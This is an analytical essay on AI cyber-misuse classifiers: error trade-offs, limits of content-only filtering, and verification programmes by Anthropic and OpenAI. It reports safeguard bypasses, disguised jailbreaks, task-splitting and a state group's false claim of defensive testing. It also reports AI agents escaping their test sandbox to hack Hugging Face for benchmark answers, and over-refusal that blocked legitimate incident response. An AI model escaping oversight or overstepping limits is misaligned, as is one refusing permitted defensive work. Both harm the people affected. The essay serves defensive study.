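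The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk dual-use category and extends into benign use. It compensates for the classifier's ordinary mistakes and gives some protection against disguised requests. Many jailbreaks get answers only to requests just inside the edge of what the classifier blocks. If those requests are harmless, such a jailbreak yields nothing dangerous.

The bell-curve model shows roughly how much this protection could help. If attackers disguise their requests well enough to lower their scores by one standard deviation, a wide filter that flags 10% of legitimate security sessions would catch 74% of malicious ones instead of 95%. A narrow filter that flags 1% of legitimate sessions would catch 34% instead of 73%, a drop nearly twice as large. An operator who expects attackers to adapt therefore has a reason to set a wider threshold than tests on undisguised requests would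 suggest. The table of cost ratios above doesn't account for such disguises, so it somewhat understates the case for wide blocking.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks as well as false refusals. It also reported an internal test in which the classifiers stopped all progress on a set of attack tasks. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test, so it shows that they recognise plain attacks but provides little evidence about disguised ones.

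### A bypass in June and a retrained classifier

Within days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

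Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

By Anthropic's account, this change prevented very little harm. The company concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. If that is right, C_FN for these requests was close to zero, and under the cost rule Anthropic should not have blocked them. The retraining makes more sense as a condition for getting the model back. Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, and the government lifted the export controls on 30 June. A company may also have to widen its filter because a regulator or the public judges it by the most alarming bypass anyone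 reports, even when that bypass does little damage.

### The 60% reduction in September

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with revised cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the safeguards block "60% fewer false positives than before" and that users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, can expect an average of about 60% fewer interventions per session. The first figure counts only mistakes, while the second includes every block or fallback. The two reductions would be nearly equal if almost all interventions were mistakes, as in the reference traffic model. Axios reported more cautiously that "some users could see" the reduction.

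In the reference model, a fall of this size would lower the share of legitimate security sessions that the filter refuses from 10% to 4%. This could happen in three ways. A better classifier could achieve it and still catch 95% of attackers if its d′ rose from 2.93 to about 3.4. The old classifier could achieve it with a higher threshold, but would then catch only 88% of attackers. Or the company could permit something it used to block, which would reduce refusals even if the classifier had not improved.

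Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, although the safeguards still redirect penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled binaries (programs in machine-runnable form, without readable source). Anthropic attributes the reduction "in part" to this permission and gives no breakdown. The new rule is also easier to apply than the old one, because a classifier can detect whether a file contains source code or a compiled program, whereas it could only guess whether a flaw would have been too difficult for other models. However, the new rule can hinder defenders, who sometimes have good reasons to examine binaries.

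Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives some evidence that the reduction in blocking went beyond newly permitted activity. Staff sampled cyber-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, which involved work such as secure coding, incident response and patching known flaws. Anthropic's policy was never meant to block this work. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's had.

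Anthropic credits the revised policy with reducing false positives on benign work too, so the reduction doesn't imply that the classifier became better at separating attackers from defenders. The policy could plausibly have this effect because code review and debugging resemble vulnerability finding, so they probably made up much of the safety margin around it. When the company stopped blocking vulnerability finding in source code, it no longer needed a margin there.

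Two other results suggest that detection did not get much worse. The new classifiers got the top score on a test that measures how many harmful examples they flag. They also held up about as well as Fable 5's against an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model, see when it was blocked, and go back to try another approach. Neither result rules out a small loss. The first test can't distinguish a very good classifier from a slightly better one if both get the top score.

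Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released between the two Fable models, allows a rough comparison. Anthropic described its safeguards as the same as Fable 5's except that they permit vulnerability discovery in source code. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi relays the company's claim that these classifiers trigger 85% less often, and notes that the share of tasks triggering them on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. If the permission was the only difference, it was enough to remove most interventions. thezvi took the size of the fall as a sign that the new classifiers differ from the old ones more than Anthropic's description suggests.

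Opus 5 is also weaker at cyberattacks than Fable 5.1, for which Anthropic kept a wider safety margin, so the 85% does not apply directly to Fable 5.1. The comparison still makes it likely that the permission accounts for much of the 60%, and perhaps most of it. Anthropic could settle the question by counting how many of the requests that Fable 5 blocked would be allowed under the new policy. If 40 of every 100 were searches for flaws in source code, for instance, the permission would account for 40 of the 60 percentage points, and blocks on everything else would have fallen from 60 to 40.

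### Scoring a request by its content

Anthropic's categories group requests by activity, but requests in the same category can differ greatly in the harm they could do. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose scoring each request on five properties instead. They developed the properties by having security experts write and label a set of prompts. The experts looked for pairs of prompts that seemed alike but deserved different decisions, and revised the definitions of the properties until they separated the prompts in each pair.

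The experts ignored what users said about their purpose because, as Linder and colleagues explain, attackers can lie. They also show that current models' decisions depend on the wrong things. Their example is a request to use a set of cloud credentials to search all of an organisation's storage for files with words like "password" in their names, download them, and clear the last day's access logs. They wrote two versions that asked for identical actions and differed only in the preamble. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other.

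The table shows how the experts scored this request.

| Property | What it measures | Lowest and highest levels | Score of the cloud request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None; full or nearly full automation | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Likelihood and severity of harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible; catastrophic | Medium |
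| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert; expert with more than 10 years' experience | Apprentice, with 1–3 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Negligible; essential | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Almost never; routinely | Low |

The request is technically easy, but fulfilling it would carry out the main steps of a theft, and few defenders would need to collect passwords and delete the logs in the same task. Most operators would probably refuse it. Under the framework, operators must decide for themselves which combinations of scores to allow.

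The analyst in the opening example asked how a program survives a reboot. Linder and colleagues score two similar requests for guides to making software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. Both have the same classification in established lists of attack techniques. The experts rated the Windows request as low offensive risk, apprentice level and quite common among legitimate users. They rated the Cisco request as medium risk, expert level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices are worse at detecting intruders. An operator could reasonably answer the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

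Which requests are refused depends heavily on the policy an operator builds from the scores. The strictest of the paper's sample policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under that policy, the operator would also refuse the Windows request, because the experts rated its defensive benefit as negligible, even though ordinary administrators often ask such things. A policy that gave weight to how often legitimate users make a request could allow it.

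The five properties correspond fairly well to the terms in the cost rule. The first three help to estimate C_FN because together they indicate how much the answer would add to an attacker's abilities and how bad the attack would be. Defensive benefit helps to estimate C_FP, and legitimate frequency determines how many users a refusal would affect. But the rule also requires p, which depends on how often attackers make the same request. A request that is rare among defenders may be even rarer among attackers. Linder and colleagues list the frequency of illegitimate use as a possible addition and suggest that the ratio of the two frequencies may matter more than legitimate frequency alone.

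The framework is not yet a working filter. Experts assigned the scores by hand and sometimes disagreed about how much expertise a task required. Their ratings of legitimate frequency were especially subjective, because each expert relied on personal experience. An operator would need to train a classifier to reproduce the scores and then measure its errors on real traffic. The framework also assesses one prompt at a time, so an attacker can split a task into pieces that each score low. Linder and colleagues accept that operators need other controls to address this.

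### A cheap screen followed by a second classifier

Judging five properties carefully would require a capable language model, which would be expensive to run on every message. Operators therefore use a cheaper first stage to select traffic for a better classifier to examine. If the first stage in the reference model selected exactly the security sessions, the second stage would process 100,000 sessions instead of 10 million.

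Fable 5.1's first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It needs little extra compute because the model already produces those activations. According to Anthropic, the probe screens all traffic and passes on whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the conversation, and the system combines its output with the probe's to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges, on variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and on attacks that its automated red teamers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

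OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex has the same two-stage structure. The second stage, a reasoning monitor, checks only the prompts that the first stage flags, so the misses from both stages add up. If the first stage's 90% target held for harmful prompts, and the reasoning monitor's 77.8% recall held for the harmful prompts that the first stage flagged, the pair would catch 70% of harmful prompts. The first stage may well do better than 90% on harmful prompts, which tend to be more obviously about hacking than the average security question. In any case, a first stage should have a very low threshold, because a later stage can correct its false positives but not its misses.

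How many false positives the second stage corrects depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the first. The reference filter flags 95 malicious and 9,990 legitimate security sessions. Suppose a second classifier also catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate security sessions overall. The next table shows three ways it could treat the sessions that the first classifier has already flagged.

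| Overlap between the two classifiers' mistakes | Malicious sessions blocked | False refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistakes are independent | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Half of the flagged legitimate sessions look like real attacks to both | 90 | 5,245 | 1.7% |
| Both classifiers flag exactly the same sessions | 95 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

In the middle row, the second classifier flags 95% of the legitimate sessions that look like attacks and only 10% of the rest. It removes most of the accidental flags, such as the furniture seller's "drop table" alarms, but very few of the flags on legitimate sessions whose content matches an attack. If the two classifiers make identical mistakes, the second adds expense but doesn't change the results.

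Combining the two scores, as Anthropic does in some form, avoids the rule that both classifiers must flag a session before the system blocks it. The benefit still depends on the overlap. Suppose that two classifiers have the same d′, and that their scores have a correlation of ρ within each group of users. Adding the scores doubles the distance between the two groups' centres and multiplies the standard deviation by √(2(1 + ρ)), so

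combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If two classifiers each have d′ = 2.93 and their scores are uncorrelated, their combined d′ is about 4.1, and the operator could catch 95% of attackers while refusing 0.6% of legitimate security sessions. Catching the same share of attackers would mean refusing about 4% of legitimate sessions at a correlation of 0.5 and about 9% at 0.9, which is hardly better than the 10% with one classifier.

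A probe and a language model probably make somewhat different mistakes. The probe might respond to the main model's internal representation of an encoded or obfuscated request, whereas the language model might use the surrounding conversation to identify that a suspicious phrase comes from a news article. These differences should help a filter catch jailbreaks and ignore stray keywords. They can't help it distinguish a licensed tester from an intruder who submits the same exchange, because both classifiers receive only the content.

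## The view that content cannot tell a defender from an attacker

Some security practitioners think defenders' exchanges resemble attackers' so often that content filters in general can't be trusted. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says a classifier trained to flag malicious content can't tell an incident responder from an attacker. It was commenting on a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

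### The Hugging Face lockout

The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software, and had left off the safeguards it applies to released models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and began searching other companies' systems for the test's solutions. No human directed them to do this. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only after it disclosed the attack.

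The agents got in through a malicious dataset, which made Hugging Face's processing servers first reveal their files and then run commands. The agents then collected passwords and keys and moved on to other servers. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and left recoverable records of about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on a single day, according to the IT firm noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

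The log was too long for anyone to read by hand in the time available, so the security team wanted AI agents to go through it, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried leading commercial models over the internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and command-and-control data (the messages through which an intruder directs hacked machines). The company concluded that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

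The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and Hugging Face ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including credentials, from leaving the company.

Hugging Face complained that safeguards had held up the investigation while no usage policy had restrained the attacker, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, went further and wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools refuse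 to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the difficulty he describes is real.

The first disclosure did not name the models. Hugging Face's longer report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Fable was presumably Fable 5, since Anthropic did not release the next version until September. It had been back in service for only about two weeks, with a retrained classifier that Anthropic admitted was more likely to flag harmless work. The Stack, a technology news site, had already reported the lockout alongside Anthropic's statement that a request must look very clearly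 safe to pass this classifier.

Neither Forlini nor noze gives the version of Opus, the wording of the prompts or the number of refused requests. They also don't report whether a separate classifier stopped the work or the models declined it themselves. In its first post, Hugging Face blamed "providers" in the plural, but the later accounts mention only Anthropic's models. If Opus refused the same requests as Fable, falling back from one to the other would not have helped.

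Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned. According to an OpenAI incident notice (2026), OpenAI responded by admitting the company to a programme that gives approved defenders looser safeguards. That may well help Hugging Face in its next investigation, but it leaves open whether a filter with no information about the user could have allowed this one.

### A limit on every content filter

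A content-only classifier must treat identical exchanges alike, but most attackers and defenders don't send identical exchanges. How well it can separate the two groups depends on how much their exchanges overlap, which can be measured by total variation distance.

Imagine a list of every exchange that a filter could receive, including the prompts, the files and the answers. For each exchange x, let A(x) be the share of attackers' exchanges that are exactly x, and let D(x) be the same share for defenders. The total variation distance between the groups is

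TV = ½ × Σ |A(x) − D(x)|

where the sum runs over the whole list. The distance is 0 if both groups send the same exchanges equally often, and 1 if no exchange ever comes from both. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the exchanges that are more common among attackers contribute exactly half of the sum. TV is therefore also the total of A(x) − D(x) over those exchanges alone.

A filter's true positive rate is the total of A(x) over the exchanges it flags, and its false positive rate is the total of D(x) over the same exchanges. The difference between the rates is the total of A(x) − D(x) over everything flagged. To make this as large as possible, the filter should flag every exchange that is more common among attackers and nothing else, and the difference then equals TV. Any other choice gives the same or less, so

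true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

A filter that decides partly at random can't escape the limit, because it gains only a fraction of each difference.

If the distance is 0.6, a filter that catches 95% of attackers must refuse at least 35% of defenders, however much data and computing power went into training it. In the reference traffic model, it would refuse about 35,000 legitimate security sessions instead of 9,990, and precision would fall from 0.86% to below 0.3%.

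The 35% is a minimum, and the real figure can be higher. In the invented figures below, the distance is also 0.6, and nothing in the content separates the two groups within a row.

| What the exchange asks for | Share of attackers' exchanges | Share of defenders' exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware or another plainly criminal tool | 40% | 0% |
| A working exploit | 35% | 15% |
| An explanation of malicious code | 20% | 25% |
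| A log summary or a software fix | 5% | 60% |

The first two rows are more common among attackers, by 40 and 20 percentage points, which gives a distance of 0.6. A filter that flags both rows catches 75% of attackers and refuses 15% of defenders, a difference of 0.6, which is exactly the limit. To catch 95% of attackers, the operator must also flag the third row, which raises refusals to 40% of defenders. If the scores followed bell curves with the same distance of 0.6, catching 95% of attackers would mean refusing about 48% of defenders.

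The formula also implies that the filter in the reference traffic model, which catches 95% of malicious sessions and flags 10% of legitimate security sessions, is possible only if the distance between those two groups is at least 0.85. If attackers and defenders send nearly the same content, no such filter can exist. Measuring real traffic could settle whether they do, but the operator would need to know which sessions came from attackers.

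The distance also depends on how much of the exchange the classifier reads. Suppose 100 attackers and 100 incident responders all paste the same malicious script. If a classifier scores only the script, the distance is 0 and it must treat both groups alike. If 90 of the attackers and 5 of the responders ask for an improved version, the distance is 0.85 for a classifier that also reads the instruction. Additional text can never reduce the distance, because a classifier could always ignore it.

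### Irreducible and correctable error

For any detection rate, the overlap sets a minimum share of defenders that a content-only filter must refuse, called the irreducible error. Refusals above this minimum are correctable in principle. In the table of invented exchanges, a filter that catches 95% of attackers must refuse 40% of defenders, so if it refused 70%, better training could remove up to 30 percentage points.

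Hugging Face says the safeguards cannot distinguish responders from attackers, which would make the error irreducible. Its evidence is that the safeguards did not distinguish them, which a correctable error would explain equally well.

Forensic analysts often work with the same payloads as attackers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* examines the working directory of an attacker who ran most of the attacks through Claude Code from someone else's hacked server. An analyst who gives those files to a model may be giving it material that was already in the attacker's own sessions. But the analyst will probably ask for something different. Suppose a log contains a command that steals a cloud server's keys. An intruder would ask for a version that works on the next server. The analyst would ask when the command ran and which keys it obtained,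 so the answer would be a time and a list rather than a new command.

A filter that reads the whole exchange has a good chance of telling reverse engineering an exploit from launching one. According to noze, though, the Claude models treated the two the same way. The filter seems to have given too much weight to the payload and too little to the task.

The log may also have been unusually easy to mistake for an attack. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, reported for the security training organisation SANS that the logged events were full of the attacking agents' monologues. A transcript of an AI model carrying out an attack is close to what a misuse classifier is built to detect. If the classifier scored the transcript as if the model were producing it now, it would detect a long automated attack in progress. This is only a guess, but it would explain why so much of the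 work was refused. Developers could address the problem by training on forensic sessions that contain such transcripts.

Anthropic's written policy counts log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign. By that standard, Fable should have accepted much of what Hugging Face asked for, which supports the view that much of the error was correctable. Some refusals may have been mistakes that retraining can reduce without letting more attackers through. Others may have come from the safety margin, which Anthropic could narrow only by missing more attackers.

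Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics at SANS, argues in *When Frontier Models Say No* that commercial providers build their restrictions for the average user, not for analysts working through huge logs. A forensic analyst may spend all day pasting in pages of attack commands, which would be unusual for an average user.

GLM-5.2's success doesn't show that it was better at recognising a defender, since it might have analysed the same log for anyone. Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis, which is why Krell still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work. That doesn't show better recognition either, because the older safeguards may also stop fewer attackers. To show that an error was correctable, a company has to reduce false refusals without lowering its detection rate.

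Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, provides some evidence of this kind. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so the reduction did not come simply from permitting those tasks.

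If this reduction and the similar one in Fable 5.1 both applied in full to the reference filter, it would refuse 4% and then 1.6% of legitimate security sessions, down from 10%. If it still caught 95% of attackers, the distance between the groups would have to be at least 0.93. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic's percentages count blocks of every kind and a claim of equal robustness is not a published detection rate. Even so, two reductions of this size are hard to reconcile with the idea that most refusals were unavoidable.

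Attackers and defenders can differ greatly across all security traffic and still be identical on a particular task. In the table of invented exchanges, attackers and defenders who want a working exploit look the same, and a defender who asks only for working exploits would be refused every time. Better filters would not help that defender, even as the average refusal rate fell.

Hugging Face or Anthropic could find out which kind of error caused the lockout by rerunning the refused requests with the same log extracts, changing only the instruction from summarising the attack to continuing it. If the filter blocked both versions at the same rate, it was failing to detect a difference in the content. If it blocked only the requests whose answers would also have advanced an attack, the objection to content filters would be much stronger.

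### Forensic tasks from easy to hard

A user could paste the same material for all four tasks, but the answers become more useful to an intruder from the top of the table to the bottom.

| Task | What the model returns | What an intruder could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a log | An account of events in order | See which of many automated actions worked |
| Extract indicators of compromise | Addresses, file names and other traces of the attack | Change those traces next time |
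| Deobfuscate malware | Readable code | Reuse or modify another person's malware |
| Reproduce an exploit to confirm a patch | A working exploit | Attack systems that lack the patch |

A summary of an attack log mostly tells intruders what they already know. Someone running thousands of automated actions might want help keeping track of them, but a summary would give them no new ability. Refusing to summarise a log because it contains attack commands is a correctable mistake, and little harm follows if a filter occasionally lets an intruder get a summary.

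Indicators of compromise are traces that help other defenders recognise the same attack, such as the address of a server that the malware contacts. The intruder normally chose them, so has little need of a list. A list of working passwords or keys found in a log is an exception. Hugging Face needed such a list to cancel the exposed credentials, and a thief who had copied the same data would want it in order to use them. A filter could let the model report where each credential appears and which account it belongs to, without printing the secret. The defender could still cancel the credential, but the thief would have to find the secret in the copied data.

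Deobfuscation means turning deliberately scrambled code or data back into a readable form. The agents that attacked Hugging Face split their messages into chunks, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the key. GLM-5.2 helped undo the scrambling.

The scrambling method, called XOR, is its own inverse, so the same operation hides a message and reveals it. Anthropic's policy permits reverse engineering but prohibits obfuscation and covert channels, and a classifier may have to distinguish them from a few lines that could serve either purpose. The surrounding request often helps, since an analyst supplies captured data to decode and an intruder building a channel supplies new messages to hide. It helps less when the scrambled item is a complete malicious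 program, because both an analyst finding out what the program did and a criminal making a new version of someone else's malware need the readable code. A plain-language explanation would satisfy many analysts and give the criminal less, but some analysts need the code.

An engineer who has to confirm that a patch works needs the same thing as an attacker, a working exploit. To check that Hugging Face's servers no longer ran commands hidden in a dataset, for example, an engineer might build a dataset that exploited the old flaw. The engineer would first try it on an unpatched copy to confirm that it worked, since otherwise its failure on the patched copy would prove nothing. Anyone with a dataset that works on the unpatched copy can use it to attack an unpatched system. The engineer can make the exploit run a harmless command, but an intruder may need to change only one line to make it run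 a damaging one.

Intruders also start from patches, since a patch shows what was wrong with the old code. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation. An engineer and an intruder can therefore send identical requests to write an exploit from a patch, with the old and new code attached.

The responders at Hugging Face faced a similar problem. Lee writes that they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure because they could not distinguish leftover benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. They had full access to the machines and good reason to look closely, but they still couldn't decide from the content. They accepted that they would replace some harmless systems, just as an operator that blocks widely accepts that it will refuse some harmless requests.

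### What an attacker gains by posing as an investigator

If filters let forensic work through, attackers have a reason to imitate it. The simplest way is to claim to be investigating an incident. Suppose that at first 60% of real responders mention an incident and only 2% of attackers do. The claim then cuts the odds that the sender is an attacker by a factor of 30, and a filter that took it into account would refuse fewer defenders. Once attackers notice, they can easily make the same claim, and it is no longer useful as evidence.

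An attacker gives up more by imitating the task itself, because they then get only the help that investigators get. Complete imitation would reduce the total variation distance to 0, and no filter could then pick out the attackers, but this would hardly matter if the answers were all log summaries.

The bound of 35% therefore matters less than it seems to, because it applies to an operator who insists on catching 95% of attackers whatever they ask for. In the table of invented exchanges, the operator could refuse 15% of defenders instead of 40% by flagging only requests for criminal tools and exploits. A quarter of the attackers' exchanges would get through, but these would provide explanations, summaries and fixes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much such answers help an attack, which the distance between the groups doesn't measure.

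Some answers to investigative questions would also help an attacker. Forlini reports that most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed, and a responder has good reason to ask why a particular attempt did. The failure may show that a security control works, or the command may just have contained a mistake, in which case the system is still exposed and the next attempt may succeed. An intruder whose command has just failed wants the same diagnosis and can ask for it without forging evidence, because the log of the failed attack is genuine.

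Anthropic's policy counts incident response as benign but prohibits debugging malware, and a question about a failed command can fit both descriptions. The model could explain why the attempt failed and how to fix the security weakness without supplying a corrected command. That would be enough for many responders, but a skilled intruder might be able to correct the command from a good explanation of the mistake.

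## The view that access should depend on who is asking and with what authority

If a defender and an intruder send the same messages, an operator can tell them apart only by using information from outside the conversation. Supporters of verification want operators to check who a user is and whether the target system's owner has agreed to the work, then loosen the filter for users who pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes. The value of these programmes depends on how hard the checks are for attackers to pass and how many defenders pass them.

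### Signals that are easy or hard to fake

The table lists what an operator can learn about a user, roughly from the easiest signal to fake to the hardest.

| Signal | What an attacker needs in order to fake it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | One sentence | Whether any of it is true |
| System prompt | A developer account and a page of text | Whether the business it describes exists |
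| Repository or case files | Invented or stolen files | Whether the user has a right to them |
| Proof of control over the target | Control of the target | Whether the control is rightful |
| Verified identity | A stolen or borrowed identity | What the person intends, and who agreed to the work |
| Vetted organisation | A company with a history, or an account at one | Whether a particular test has the owner's consent |

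A business that builds on a model describes its product and users in a system prompt, which might say that every user is an analyst at a hospital. Anyone with a developer account can write that, so it is hardly better evidence than a user's own claim unless the AI company has checked the business. Case files take more effort to fake, but a language model can quickly invent a plausible one, and an intruder may have a real one stolen from the victim.

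A user can prove control of a system by doing something that only an administrator could do. Anthropic, for example, has customers run a command inside their cloud account when they link it to its verification programme. If an operator applied the same check to targets, an intruder could not get help with a server they had not yet entered. The check would not stop someone who had already taken over the server, or someone who installs popular software on their own machine to look for flaws in it, since they control that copy.

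Checking a user's passport makes them traceable, which should deter criminals who fear arrest more than it deters spies whose government protects them. The check doesn't show that a client agreed to a security test. An organisation with contracts and a reputation has more to lose from misuse than an individual does, but an employee can still exceed their instructions.

### Why a free claim stops working

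A claim to be investigating an incident loses its value as evidence of legitimate use once attackers copy it, and can even count against the person who makes it. If a share h of legitimate users and a share a of attackers make the claim, it multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by a / h. Once the filter relaxes for users who make the claim, attackers can get more help by making it and lose nothing, so a rises towards 1. Many legitimate users never learn of the rule or don't bother to explain themselves, so h might stay at 60%. If a reaches 90%, the claim multiplies the odds by 1.5, which makes it weak evidence of an attack. That may be one reason why claims of authority have been associated with more refusals.

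Nobody gains by faking an admission of bad intent, so it is more credible than a claim of good intent. Anthropic refuses any request with stated malicious intent, even from users it has approved for its highest tier.

A signal stays useful if faking it is more trouble to an attacker than the access is worth, while giving it honestly is still worthwhile for a defender. A fee that everyone pays would do little, since a successful extortionist can afford more than most students. Anthropic asks some small testing firms for a business registration at least one year old, which an established firm already has but a new front company would have to wait a year to get. Penalties for lying also help. OpenAI makes an organisation's application answers and attestations part of its contract, so a false answer is a breach.

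In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a false claim of authority to get Claude's help with cyberattacks. Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-1002, detected it in mid-September using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. The company describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to cooperate. The group's software also divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, so the claim was probably not enough by itself. The sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection, but Claude had no way to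 verify the claim when the operators made it, and a real penetration tester might well have said the same thing.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI was already checking identity documents in 2025, but an analyst told IT Brew (2025) in April that the checks covered organisations rather than individual users. The company launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for the programme with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the software or someone preparing to attack it. The programme began with automated identity checks. In April 2026 OpenAI added tiers for people who gave more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

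In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported. Daybreak is OpenAI's whole range of security products. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Red is for penetration testing and exploit development and requires stronger verification. What each tier unlocks depends on the model, according to OpenAI's help pages.

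| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
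| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at sign-in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the identity check as a government ID check combined with "know your customer" checks, the kind banks carry out. Organisations apply once, through an administrator, who then chooses which staff or projects get access.

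The looser safeguards are off by default, even for approved users. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, an approved user has to turn them on before making a request. An analyst can therefore do ordinary programming under the standard safeguards and use the looser ones only for security work, which reduces the harm a mistake or a hijacked session can cause.

Members may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers.

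### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single, free level of access for the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 the company replaced this with three tiers and added Claude Mythos, the restricted line of models whose public version is Fable. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the reason for the arrangement: the company's general models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", but defenders also need the strongest tools.

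| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
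| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In October Anthropic aimed to answer applicants within seven business days. Under the newer targets in the table, defenders should get an answer sooner, while Anthropic acknowledges a queue for offensive testers.

For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity or business, describe their security work and attest to basic security controls. For Red Team Access, they also have to show that offensive testing is their job. A testing firm can do this with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a software flaw. A smaller firm without either needs the year-old registration, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. An in-house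 team has to document its employer's security programme and its own skills. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Some activities remain prohibited in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it
- physical damage
- extortion
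- election interference

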